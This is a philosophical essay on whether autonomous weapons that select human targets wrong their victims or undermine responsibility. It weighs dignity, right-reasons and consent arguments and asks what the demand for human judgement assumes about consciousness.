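Still, an analyst who approves a target every fifteen seconds is clearly in danger of being blamed unfairly. If he approves a school, his superiors can truthfully say that a human being made the decision, which draws attention away from whoever decided that fifteen seconds was enough. Requiring his approval may therefore make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Sparrow feared the same injustice for the commander, but the analyst has even less power to prevent the death.

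### Who has to answer, and from when

If the human role is meant to make someone answerable, that person must understand the weapon and know that she will answer for what it does, as the tracing condition requires, and she must be free to refuse to use it. She needs all this by the time she releases the weapon, because she may be unable to stop it afterwards. Someone else's later approval adds to responsibility only if that person has the information and time to say no for good reasons.

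A drone that hunts for a model of truck might kill a farmer who owns one. Its commander can answer for his death if she knew that a few farmers owned these trucks, asked how often the software confused their trucks with military ones, and chose the area accordingly. She can explain to his family what she knew and why she took the risk, even if they never forgive her. She doesn't have to watch the drone to be answerable. But if its software kept changing in flight, she could answer only for launching a weapon she didn't understand.

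Some of the people who should answer for a death are far from the battlefield. Under the American directive, for instance, an investigator could ask the senior officials who approved a weapon why they accepted a known error rate. Such an inquiry depends on surviving records. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* recommends documenting the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers throughout a system's life, in a form that independent reviewers can use.

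Someone can be answerable for each death without approving each engagement. A commander who understands her weapon and its surroundings can answer for several deaths she authorised together, much as an artillery officer does. Anyone who thinks a person must decide on each death individually needs a different argument, such as that the victim is owed a human decision.

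## Whether being killed by a machine wrongs the victim

A soldier is guarding an enemy ammunition store when a drone that searches for armed men finds and kills him. He was a lawful target, the drone hurt nobody else, and the commander who launched it understood the weapon and is ready to answer for his death. Many people still feel that this is worse than being shot by a sniper. If they are right, the reason can't be an error, a breach of the law or a gap in responsibility.

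Critics of autonomous weapons often fail to distinguish two arguments. According to the dignity argument, the guard is wronged because nobody who understood what his life was worth decided to end it. According to the right-reasons argument, killing is permissible only when the attacker acts for the right reasons, and a machine has no reasons. A human attacker can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A sniper who hates the guard's people may have watched him for an hour and known exactly what she was ending, but she killed him for a bad reason. An officer who shells a trench may have excellent reasons and know nothing about the men in it.

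### A human decision about each life

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gives the fullest early version of the dignity argument. He argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human being has found the force legitimate "in each and every case". In his view, the rule of distinction requires an attacker to consider the lives that may be lost, as well as to distinguish combatants from civilians. A machine that distinguished them perfectly would still not fulfil the first requirement. A person in the loop might not fulfil it either, since Asaro thinks someone who hurriedly approves a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton".

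His model is a court of law. Due process, as he understands it, is the right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to human understanding. He would reject an automated judge however well it performed. The comparison fits war rather badly, because a sniper doesn't give the guard a hearing either, and the law lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers in their sleep. It fits policing much better, since the police may normally shoot only as a last resort and a suspect can explain himself or give up. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used some of his strongest language about policing. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him as calling the use of unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

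In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns had already asked whether it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill in war, even if they obeyed the law, saved lives on average and killed only enemy fighters. The question rested on the belief that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality". When he presented the report, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. But he recommended only that states suspend the testing, production and use of such weapons until there was an internationally agreed framework, and he left open the possibility that their advocates might justify particular uses.

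Human Rights Watch also argues that machines can't understand or respect the value of a life because they aren't alive, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. The complaint about data points also applies to an analyst who approves a name from a list after twenty seconds, so it isn't a reason to prefer him to a machine.

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. A person's life has a worth that an attacker must take into account before ending it.
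2. Taking it into account means that someone who understands this worth considers whether to kill this person.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its victim, the weapon doesn't understand this worth, and nobody else considers the victim.
4. So the attack wrongs the victim, even if he is a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

Few people would claim that today's weapons understand the value of a life, but the commander may have considered the guard's. Although she never saw him, she may have thought about whoever would be guarding the store that night and decided that military necessity justified killing that person. Asaro's phrase "each and every case" implies that such general consideration is not enough. Whether Asaro's demand is justified depends on why an attacker owes the guard any consideration.

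### Kant and the price of a life

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished things that have a price from things that have dignity. If something has a price, something else of equal value can replace it. Nothing can replace a person in this way, so Kant held that we must always treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. He still accepted defensive war and the death penalty, though he thought a state at war must not use assassins or poisoners, because they would destroy the trust that a later peace requires.

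Kant's rule against treating people merely as means applies to what persons do. A drone can't break it, because it has no purposes of its own for which to use the guard. If anyone breaks the rule, the commander does, but she doesn't obviously use him as a means either. She kills him because he is in her way, whereas a general who kills civilians to frighten their government is using them. Kant's remark that persons have dignity rather than a price seems to offer a more promising objection, since a program that allows three civilian deaths for an ammunition store has put something like a price on them. But a staff officer who applies the same limit from a printed table has done so too.

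Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea to killing in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save other people. It also held that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers aboard would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them to the consequences of their own choice. The court's distinction therefore depended on why each person was a target. The case did not involve machines, and a conscript on guard duty has chosen far less than a hijacker has. Still, if dignity depends on why the guard is a target, a machine that attacks only legitimate targets need not violate it.

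### Nagel on hostility between persons

In *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why some acts of war seem wrong even when they would save lives overall. He answered that hostility is a relation between persons, so an attacker has to direct it at the person himself, because of something about him that makes it appropriate. On this view, a soldier can kill a man and still treat him as a person.

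Nagel suggested imagining what the attacker could say to the victim. A rescuer who leaves someone in a fire can tell him that she has to save the others, but nobody could decently tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to be burned to give their government an incentive to surrender.

Sparrow based his later objection to autonomous weapons on Nagel. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins explain his reasoning in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Sparrow thinks a just attacker has to establish a relation with her target by acknowledging what makes him a legitimate target. If a robot selects him, Sparrow thinks that nobody has really decided to kill him, and that this is profoundly disrespectful.

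Skerker and colleagues share Sparrow's unease but don't think he has found its source. They doubt that a machine could come between the commander and the guard unless it were a full moral agent, and in that case it could acknowledge the guard's status itself. Two of them had argued earlier that accurate machines might satisfy Nagel better than soldiers do, because Nagel objected to attacking an army by killing civilians. Sparrow answered that some weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of those they kill, however many civilians they spare. Skerker and colleagues reply that the usual examples, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a drone's bullet need not hurt more than a sniper's.

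The commander could pass Nagel's test fairly well. She could tell the guard that she had him killed because he was defending shells that would have fallen on her troops, and that she had sent the drone only against armed men at that ammunition store. But she couldn't tell him that anyone had looked at him before the drone killed him.

### The shell and the drone

The parity objection holds that whatever is supposed to be wrong with autonomous weapons is also true of weapons that nearly everyone accepts. For example, an artillery officer might fire at a trench where she believes there are thirty enemy soldiers, and the shell might kill nine of them. If the dignity argument requires a decision about each man, her attack fails that requirement as clearly as an autonomous drone attack does. If a decision about the men in the trench as a group is enough, a commander who sends a drone to the same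 trench has made that decision too. The objection also applies to bombing from high altitude, where the crew may see no more than the outline of a barracks.

Landmines are a better case for the defenders, because when an ordinary mine explodes, nobody has decided anything about the person who stepped on it. Heyns accepted the comparison and listed the lack of a human decision among the reasons for banning mines, although campaigners against mines mostly argued that they keep maiming civilians long after a war. Asaro calls mines precursors of autonomous weapons. He would let treaty negotiators consider exceptions for systems such as missile defences, which normally shoot at objects.

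A defender could argue that the drone differs from the shell because it discriminates among the men in the trench. It kills the one with a rifle and spares the one carrying a stretcher, and no person made that choice. But the shell also kills one man and spares his neighbour, depending on where the fragments fly, and being killed by chance hardly seems more respectful than being killed for carrying a rifle. The criterion can still be insulting, as it would be if the software had learned to select people by skin colour.

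Another possible difference is mercy. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people can choose not to kill even when killing would be permissible. George Orwell described doing this in the Spanish Civil War, when he saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. A drone would probably have correctly classified the man as a combatant, but Orwell didn't shoot, partly because the man suddenly looked like a fellow creature.

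Mercy is by definition something the victim has no right to, so a machine doesn't wrong him by being unable to show it. The soldier Orwell spared because he was holding up his trousers would have had no grounds for complaint if another rifleman had shot him. Artillery crews can't notice such details either. The loss of mercy could still matter for war as a whole. Heyns feared, in part, that if armies replaced soldiers with machines built to meet the minimum standard, nobody on the battlefield would be able to exceed it.

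### How much "dignity" can mean

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that people were stretching the concept of dignity too far, and that it makes little difference to the victims of an air attack whether the bomber has a crew. Amanda Sharkey reviewed the claims and the criticisms in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). She concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses of the word, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

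Arguments from dignity are hard to assess partly because "dignity" can mean composure, freedom from humiliation, or a worth that nobody can lose. A guard whom a machine kills instantly keeps his composure and isn't humiliated, so the claim that his death violates his dignity has to concern worth. Villagers who live for months under armed drones, not knowing what movement might set one off, have a much more ordinary complaint about humiliation, and they would have it even if the drones never fired.

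Dignity can also count against what a person wants for himself. In the 1990s French authorities banned "dwarf-tossing" shows as an offence to human dignity, over the protests of Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by being thrown. Similarly, if machines were more accurate than soldiers and more likely to accept surrender, the guard might prefer to face one, and a campaigner would have to tell him that doing so would violate his dignity.

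The vagueness of "dignity" makes the parity objection harder to answer, because a defender needs a sense of the word in which the drone violates the victim's dignity and the shell doesn't. Vagueness alone doesn't refute the argument, though, since lawyers work with vague words all the time.

### Killing for the right reasons

The right-reasons argument has older roots in Christian thinking about just war. Augustine thought the real evils of war were the love of violence, cruelty and the lust for power, and he told a Roman general, Boniface, to kill out of necessity, not desire. Thomas Aquinas made right intention one of his three conditions for a just war, along with proper authority and a just cause. The modern law of war has no such condition, partly because courts can rarely establish what a soldier or a government intended.

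Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applied this tradition to machines in 2015, alongside their argument that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a code. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A sufficiently advanced autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. Acting for a reason takes mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or the ability to treat something as a reason.
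4. Machines have neither.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to letting such a weapon decide, even if it always chooses the right target.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the first premise with the example of a soldier who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When that group's army invades his country, he enlists and kills many of its soldiers, obeying every rule of war. There seems to be something wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier would have killed the same men. Their second example is a sociopathic soldier who hates nobody, but to whom the moral reasons for and against killing mean nothing. An army may fail to screen out every such recruit, but it would be disturbing if it sought them out. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think deploying autonomous weapons would be much the same.

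The example of the hateful soldier may prove less than Skerker, Purves and Jenkins want. John Stuart Mill wrote that a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if he only hopes for payment. His motive affects what we think of him but not whether he should have jumped in. Similarly, the hateful soldier could be a bad man who kills permissibly. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge a related problem. A machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

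The premise seems more plausible in a different example. A man shoots a stranger out of spite, and it turns out that the stranger was about to set off a bomb. The shot saved lives, but the man can hardly claim to have been defending anyone, because he didn't know about the bomb. So it does seem to matter that whoever kills knows what justifies the killing.

The commander who sent the drone to the store did know. This is the most natural reply to the right-reasons argument: the reasons come from her, and nobody asks whether a shell has good intentions. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would answer that a shell doesn't choose. They have in mind weapons well beyond today's automatic ship's guns, whose choices might puzzle even their makers. But if such a weapon has no beliefs or desires, it is odd to describe it as deciding in a sense that calls for moral reasons. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous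 weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as unsound. (James Simpson is not the Simpson who wrote with Müller.)

The argument is stronger the more moral judgement people leave to the machine. If the commander has decided that armed men at the store are targets, and the drone only has to find them, her reasons cover the guard's death. If the drone also has to judge whether killing him is worth the risk to a family next door, then nobody's reasons settled the question where reasons mattered most.

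Here is how the arguments apply to particular weapons. "Acceptable" means only that the attack passes on that one ground.

| Attack | Dignity, if it needs a decision about each person | Dignity, if a decision about the group is enough | Right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper shoots the guard | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the sniper |
| Officer shells a trench | Wrong | Acceptable | Depends on the officer |
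| Crew bombs a barracks from high altitude | Wrong | Acceptable | Depends on whoever ordered it |
| Ordinary landmine | Wrong | Doubtful, since nobody knows who will come | Depends on whoever laid it |
| Landmine that recognises and spares civilians | Wrong | Doubtful | Open to objection, because the mine chooses |
| Drone hunts armed men at the store | Wrong | Acceptable | Open to objection, if finding them counts as deciding |

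Only the right-reasons argument distinguishes the drone from the shell and the bomb. It has an awkward result for mines, because it counts against a mine that spares children but not against one that doesn't. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this result, saying that the objection to the first mine is real but that the mine's better targeting may outweigh it.

### What soldiers have agreed to

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins also look for a difference between the drone and the shell from the victim's side. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other, whichever side has the just cause. One explanation is a kind of contract. The guard gave up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers when he joined the army, and they gave up the same right when they joined theirs.

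In their view, he gave it up only to agents who can weigh moral reasons, including reasons not to kill him. They think machines can't do this, because a being with no projects of its own and no sense that it will die can't understand the value of a life. Since a machine can't hold the privilege of killing the guard, the commander can't transfer it to one. If she sends the drone anyway, she breaks the contract, which is the disrespect Sparrow noticed. An officer who fires a shell exercises the privilege herself, so she keeps the contract.

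Whether this works depends on what counts as transferring the privilege. A surgeon whose patient has agreed to an operation may use a robotic arm but may not hand the scalpel to a passer-by. The drone resembles the robotic arm when it searches for armed men at a place the commander has chosen, but it begins to resemble the passer-by when it selects on its own which places and people to attack.

The terms of this unwritten contract are also open to doubt. Soldiers have been joining armies that face minefields for well over a century. If every state openly adopted autonomous weapons, the next generation of volunteers would presumably know what they were agreeing to, and the disrespect might disappear. The account doesn't easily cover conscripts either, as its defenders admit, and civilians never gave up any right to anyone. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins want to explain why so many people find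 these weapons grotesque, and don't claim to refute those who reject the moral equality of combatants. Their explanation is plausible when the victims are professional soldiers.

### A machine that would kill fewer civilians

In a hypothetical case, forty enemy fighters are hiding in a town, and all of them will die whether soldiers or autonomous drones clear it. The attacker expects twelve civilians to die if soldiers clear it house by house, and four if drones do.

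Asaro answers that if software can tell fighters from civilians better than people can, a soldier should use its advice and make the decision himself. This is a good answer when there is time and a working radio link, because it may save the eight civilians and still leave the decision to a human. If the enemy is jamming the link, the soldier can't do this, and somebody has to choose between possibly saving the civilians and keeping the decision human.

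Asaro holds that no level of performance can substitute for a human decision, and Heyns wrote that if machine killing is wrong in principle, "no other consideration" can justify it. Someone who holds this view and still sends in the soldiers would have to tell eight families that their relatives died so that a human would decide whether to kill the fighters. That is very hard to say to them, by Nagel's own test. She could avoid having to say this by calling off the attack, but then the fighters may kill people elsewhere. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection, though they don't say how many fewer. People who defend the drones needn't rely on adding up lives, since they can argue from the risk to each civilian, as Simpson and Müller do.

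Other defenders of autonomous weapons also consider the risk to the attacker's own soldiers. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that a state must spare its troops unnecessary "moral, psychological, and lethal risk", and must therefore deploy autonomous weapons once they obey the law as well as remotely piloted drones do on average. Remote pilots already face almost no lethal risk, so replacing them would mostly reduce moral and psychological risks, such as having to live with the memory of watching a target die.

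Heyns would see that gain as a loss, because a person who remembers the guard has reckoned with his death. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz similarly argue that autonomous killing dehumanises those who kill as well as those who die, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse. It would be cruel to traumatise a pilot just so that somebody is troubled by a death. But a country whose people are never troubled by the deaths it causes may find it easier to go on killing, which is a reason to worry about the weapons even if they don't wrong the guard.

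### The moral line in public appeals

Versions of the dignity argument appear regularly in diplomacy. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that states should not cross, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. In July 2026 Guterres called it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control and judgement, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, which also reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. He and Spoljaric repeated their joint appeal that August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", in the text that the ICRC published.

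The 2026 appeal doesn't use the word "dignity" or explain why the line is where it is. Most of its reasons are practical, such as the danger to civilians and the difficulty of establishing responsibility. Its proposed prohibitions are also narrower than Asaro's. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that the appeal stops short of a blanket ban, and Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters that the organisation wanted to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

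A rule of that kind would let a machine sink a frigate with two hundred sailors aboard but not shoot a guard outside an ammunition store. If people have a right that no machine should decide to kill them, the sailors have it too. The attacker knows they are aboard, even if their deaths are arguably incidental to targeting the ship. The ICRC's practical reasons fit the rule much better than such a right does, since a sensor can recognise a frigate far more reliably than it can recognise a man trying to surrender.

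## Whether the doctrine assumes something about human consciousness

People who object to a machine killing the guard at the ammunition store often say that the machine isn't conscious. But "conscious" has several meanings, and someone can be conscious in one sense and not in another. The rules armed forces follow don't rest on any theory of consciousness, though some arguments for those rules may need one, depending on what the person in the loop has that the machine lacks.

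### Five meanings

A sentry on a cold night has five features that people may have in mind when they call him conscious.

- *Attention.* He is awake and has the road in mind, so he can reason about what he sees there and remember it later. If he starts daydreaming about his dinner, he is no longer conscious of the road in this sense.
- *Experience.* His feet hurt, and there is something it is like for him to feel that. This is phenomenal consciousness.
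- *Understanding.* He grasps what things mean. He can tell that a bedsheet tied to a broom handle is a white flag, although no instructor ever mentioned bedsheets.
- *Free will.* He makes his own choices, in whatever sense people must do so to deserve blame. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives the opposite case of someone injected with a drug that makes him helplessly angry.
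- *Being a living human.* He belongs to our species and is alive. This would still be true under a general anaesthetic, when he would attend to nothing and feel nothing.

Attention and experience are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in people. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) follows the philosopher Ned Block in separating them. Information is "access conscious" if other parts of the mind can use it, for example in memory and reasoning. A missile's guidance program uses what its radar detects, so its computer could have something similar to access consciousness without feeling anything.

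Having an ability is also different from using it. A general who is asleep still understands maps.

### What each justification needs

The table shows which of these features the person in the loop must have for each justification to work. "Disputed" means that philosophers who accept the justification disagree about whether the person must have the feature.

| Justification | Attention | Experience | Understanding | Free will | Living human |
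|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing error | Yes, while checking | No | Enough to spot a mistake | No | No |
| Legal judgement | Yes, while judging | Disputed | Yes | No | Only if the law addresses people alone |
| Responsibility | Yes, when authorising the attack | Disputed | Yes | Yes, in some sense | No |
| Dignity | Yes, when deciding | Probably | Yes | Probably | Some versions need a being that can die |
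| Right reasons | Yes, when deciding | Disputed | Yes | Probably | No |

Preventing error is the reason for human judgement that assumes the least about consciousness. The person checking has to pay attention and know enough to recognise a mistake. Being human helps only because people tend to miss different mistakes from those software misses. Anything else that reliably flagged every mislabelled school would also do the job well.

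Legal judgement needs understanding, and some philosophers think that understanding needs experience. On Hubert Dreyfus's view, for example, a commander who had never felt anything could not properly weigh a family's lives against the military value of destroying a bridge. The ICRC's argument that the law addresses people concerns whom the law binds, so it doesn't depend on whether understanding needs experience, and it would hold even if nobody knew anything about how people's minds work.

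The responsibility argument seems vulnerable if it depends on free will, because some philosophers think nobody has free will. If they are right, putting a person in the loop doesn't make anyone deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by accepting that people can be responsible even if their decisions have ordinary physical causes. But anyone who accepts that can't deny that a machine is responsible just because physical causes determine its output, and has to find some other difference, such as that the machine doesn't understand the reasons for and against what it does.

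The dignity argument comes closest to requiring conscious experience. Christof Heyns wanted somebody to "internalize" the loss of each life, which seems to require more than knowing how many people died. He also objected that machines lack mortality, and Human Rights Watch objected that they aren't alive, but neither objection is about conscious experience. A machine with a backup copy might feel a great deal and still have nothing to fear from death.

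The right-reasons argument requires an agent to have beliefs and desires, or at least to be able to treat something as a reason. Semler points out that beliefs don't seem to need any feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. If so, a machine might act for good reasons without feeling anything.

### An officer who feels nothing

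The philosopher David Chalmers made famous the thought experiment of the philosophical "zombie", an exact physical copy of a person that behaves just as the person does but has no experiences. The idea is older than the name, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two early versions. In 1931 the philosopher Stout described a whole world like this, though he did not find it credible. A 1970 version described an "imitation man" whose brain states matched ours but who felt no pain.

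Suppose the commander who sends the drone to the ammunition store is a philosophical zombie, someone who behaves like a conscious person but feels nothing. She studies the map, worries aloud about the family living next to the store and tells her husband that she is sleeping badly. If anyone asks whether she is conscious, she says she is.

A hypothetical commander who behaved like any other but had no conscious experiences would catch as many errors as an ordinary commander and make the same decisions about proportionality, in the same words. A court would convict or acquit her on the same evidence. The American directive on autonomous weapons would accept her, as would every army, since no medical examination could find anything unusual. Even if these institutions want a commander to have experiences, they have no way to check that she does.

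Whether the decision-maker had conscious experience might matter only to the guard. If he was owed a decision by someone who felt the gravity of killing him, he didn't get one. But then whether the drone wronged him depends on a fact that no investigation could establish. That makes experience an awkward basis for a rule that officials have to enforce, though it doesn't refute the dignity argument, because a fact can matter even if nobody can discover it.

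Many philosophers think zombies are impossible, because anything physically identical to a conscious person would have to be conscious too. That would rule out a zombie commander, but it wouldn't show that a machine is conscious. A computer might behave like an officer without being physically much like one, so it could lack experience even if zombies are impossible.

### Whether blame requires feeling

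Whether the zombie commander is really to blame for a bad strike is the part that philosophers dispute most. Himma, whose article appeared in 2009, argues that blame makes sense only for conscious beings. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
2. Knowing right from wrong takes moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, an eye for the facts that make a principle relevant, and the ability to apply it in clear cases.
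3. Each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

The third step is the controversial one. Himma supports it by saying that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. That explains why punishing a drone would be pointless, but it less clearly shows that a drone couldn't recognise a wrong. One of his examples of applying a principle is seeing that setting fire to a person falls under the rule against murder, and today's language models classify cases like that easily. They might do so without really grasping the rule, but then what they lack is understanding, and Himma would need a further argument that understanding requires feeling.

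Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, bases her argument on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it doesn't know what pain is. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction and can't want to relieve her aching arms.

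Véliz argues that feeling works as an "internal moral lab" in people. Someone about to injure another person may flinch as he remembers what pain is like. He doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour, but he needs to have felt some. Without feeling, what engineers call a machine's values are only items on a list with numbers attached. She adds that a killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about what it has done.

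Semler accepts that people usually learn about right and wrong with the help of their feelings, but denies that this is the only way to learn. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why turning refugees away is wrong, and many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what it is like to be one. In each case they know that a being is suffering and why that counts against the act, and Semler thinks a being without feelings could know this too.

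Everyone in those examples has felt something, though, even if not the particular thing in question. Véliz could say that a small amount of experience makes the rest of their understanding possible. Semler anticipates this objection and admits that her reply is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without experience. She mainly argues that those who insist on experience have to explain what it adds. A zombie that has injured someone could explain why doing so was wrong and offer compensation, and Semler doesn't see why its lack of feeling should excuse it.

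Semler seems to have the better argument about knowledge, but Véliz's case is stronger when it is about caring. She follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. A sociopath, for example, may know that his victim is in pain and not care. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still *desire* that other people do well, because a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. On a crude version of that view, any drone that steers away from children would want them to live, which is hard to accept. Semler requires much more, including moral concepts and the ability to weigh competing reasons, but it is unclear whether all of this would amount to caring.

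The dispute makes little difference to the weapons that armies have now. Semler doesn't claim that any existing machine is a moral agent. Véliz also objects on practical grounds to calling algorithms moral agents, because people would then blame the software and let its makers and users go free. That is a good reason to hold commanders and designers responsible even if Semler is right about consciousness.

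Semler leaves open a possibility that matters for the guard: an unfeeling machine could be a moral agent and still might be the wrong agent to make certain decisions, such as how long a criminal should spend in prison. Anyone who thinks the decision to kill is of this kind has to explain why it requires a being that can feel. Heyns's idea that somebody should bear the burden of killing is a start, but it is also the part of his argument that the zombie case makes hardest to apply.

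### The man in the Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that computers can't understand anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his own summary. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the book to send back correct answers, so they believe that someone in the room knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle argues that a computer also only handles symbols according to instructions, so running a program can't by itself make it understand.

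The questions passed to the man in Searle's room could be about air strikes. One slip of paper might describe a garage full of shells, a bridge and a family of five, and contain a question about whether the attack would be lawful. The man would look up the symbols and pass out an excellent answer, with reasons, without knowing that there was a war. If Searle is right, a model that answered every question correctly on a test of the law of war might be in the same position, and nobody could say that it had exercised judgement.

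A common reply is that the room as a whole, including the man and the book, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person understands English although none of her brain cells does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years without settling it.

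The man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious the whole time and still doesn't understand what he is answering, so experience isn't enough for understanding. This doesn't settle whether understanding can occur without experience, and someone could hold that a program might understand a question without feeling anything. Searle later presented his argument as being about consciousness too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original version doesn't directly support this.

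The argument also applies to people. In a forerunner of it from the 1940s, Alan Turing wrote instructions that let a person play chess by following simple steps, without having to know that it was chess. An analyst who compares a label with a checklist and clicks "approve" may be doing something similar. He knows English, but if he can't see what the label is based on, he understands the strike hardly better than the man in the room does, and his presence doesn't supply the understanding that the machine lacks.

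### Moral agents without minds

Other philosophers want to call some machines moral agents without asking about their minds at all. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call this "mind-less morality". In their account, an agent has to meet three conditions:

- it responds to what happens around it (interactivity);
- it can change its own state without being prompted (autonomy);
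- it can change the rules by which it does this (adaptability).

An agent is morally good if all its actions stay on the right side of a set threshold, and evil if any of them crosses it. For example, if the threshold forbids attacks on schools, a drone that learns in flight and then bombs a school is evil, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on how closely one looks. An officer who sees only a drone's attacks will see its behaviour change from one hour to the next. The engineer who wrote its learning program may see a single fixed procedure. Floridi and Sanders accept both descriptions, as long as people say which one they are using.

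This way of talking could be useful for deciding which drones to ground. But Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility, and an agent in their sense may have no free will, mental states or responsibility. Such an agent couldn't replace the commander in the responsibility argument, because her role there is to be answerable. Véliz objects that being a moral agent means being responsible for what one does. She is right on the usual definition, which includes being open to blame, but Floridi and Sanders are proposing a different one.

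Behdadi and Munthe suggest a third option, which is to ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, rather than what machines are like inside. For weapons, the answer seems fairly easy. A court martial exists partly to deter other soldiers and partly to give victims an explanation, and putting a drone on trial would do neither. This approach suits lawyers and diplomats, who can agree on how to treat a machine while disagreeing about minds. It helps less with the dignity argument, which is about what the killer is like as well as how others should treat it.

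### A machine that is conscious

Suppose engineers build a drone whose experience is about as rich as a dog's. It enjoys flying and dislikes loud noises, but it can't think about whether killing a guard is justified. It still couldn't replace the commander under any of the five arguments. Its feelings would only give the army another creature's welfare to consider. Himma similarly counts dogs as agents, since they can act, but not as rational agents, since they can't deliberate on reasons.

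A machine that also understood what it was doing and chose freely would be a much harder case. It might decline to shoot a man because he was holding up his trousers. If it killed a prisoner, it could feel ashamed, and a court could perhaps punish it. It could satisfy the responsibility and right-reasons arguments by itself, and most of the dignity argument. Anyone who still thought it should not decide to kill would have to argue that it isn't human or that it can't die. The army would also have to ask what right it had to send such a being to war.

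Research in 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled whether machines can be conscious even in the simpler way. In 2025 *Nature* published an experiment that supporters of two leading theories had planned together. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Brain recordings from 256 people contradicted important predictions of both. A computer program could in principle have a global workspace, whereas integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer has next to no consciousness, whatever program it runs.

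Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and other researchers have assessed AI systems without choosing a theory of consciousness, by checking them for features that several theories associate with it. In 2023 they concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued since then that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case better software won't produce it.

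Examining a machine's insides may not help much either. The seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until someone could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on other parts and nothing to explain a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same would be true of an enlarged brain. The machine's own answers aren't reliable, because a system trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. No one could currently apply a rule that let only conscious machines decide to kill.

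### The operator who approves from habit

An operator has been approving targets since early morning. By four in the afternoon, he is pressing the button as each request appears while thinking about his daughter's school play. He is human, awake and aware of the ache in his back, he understands the law of war, and nobody is forcing him, but he contributes no more to the decisions than a timer that approves every target after fifteen seconds.

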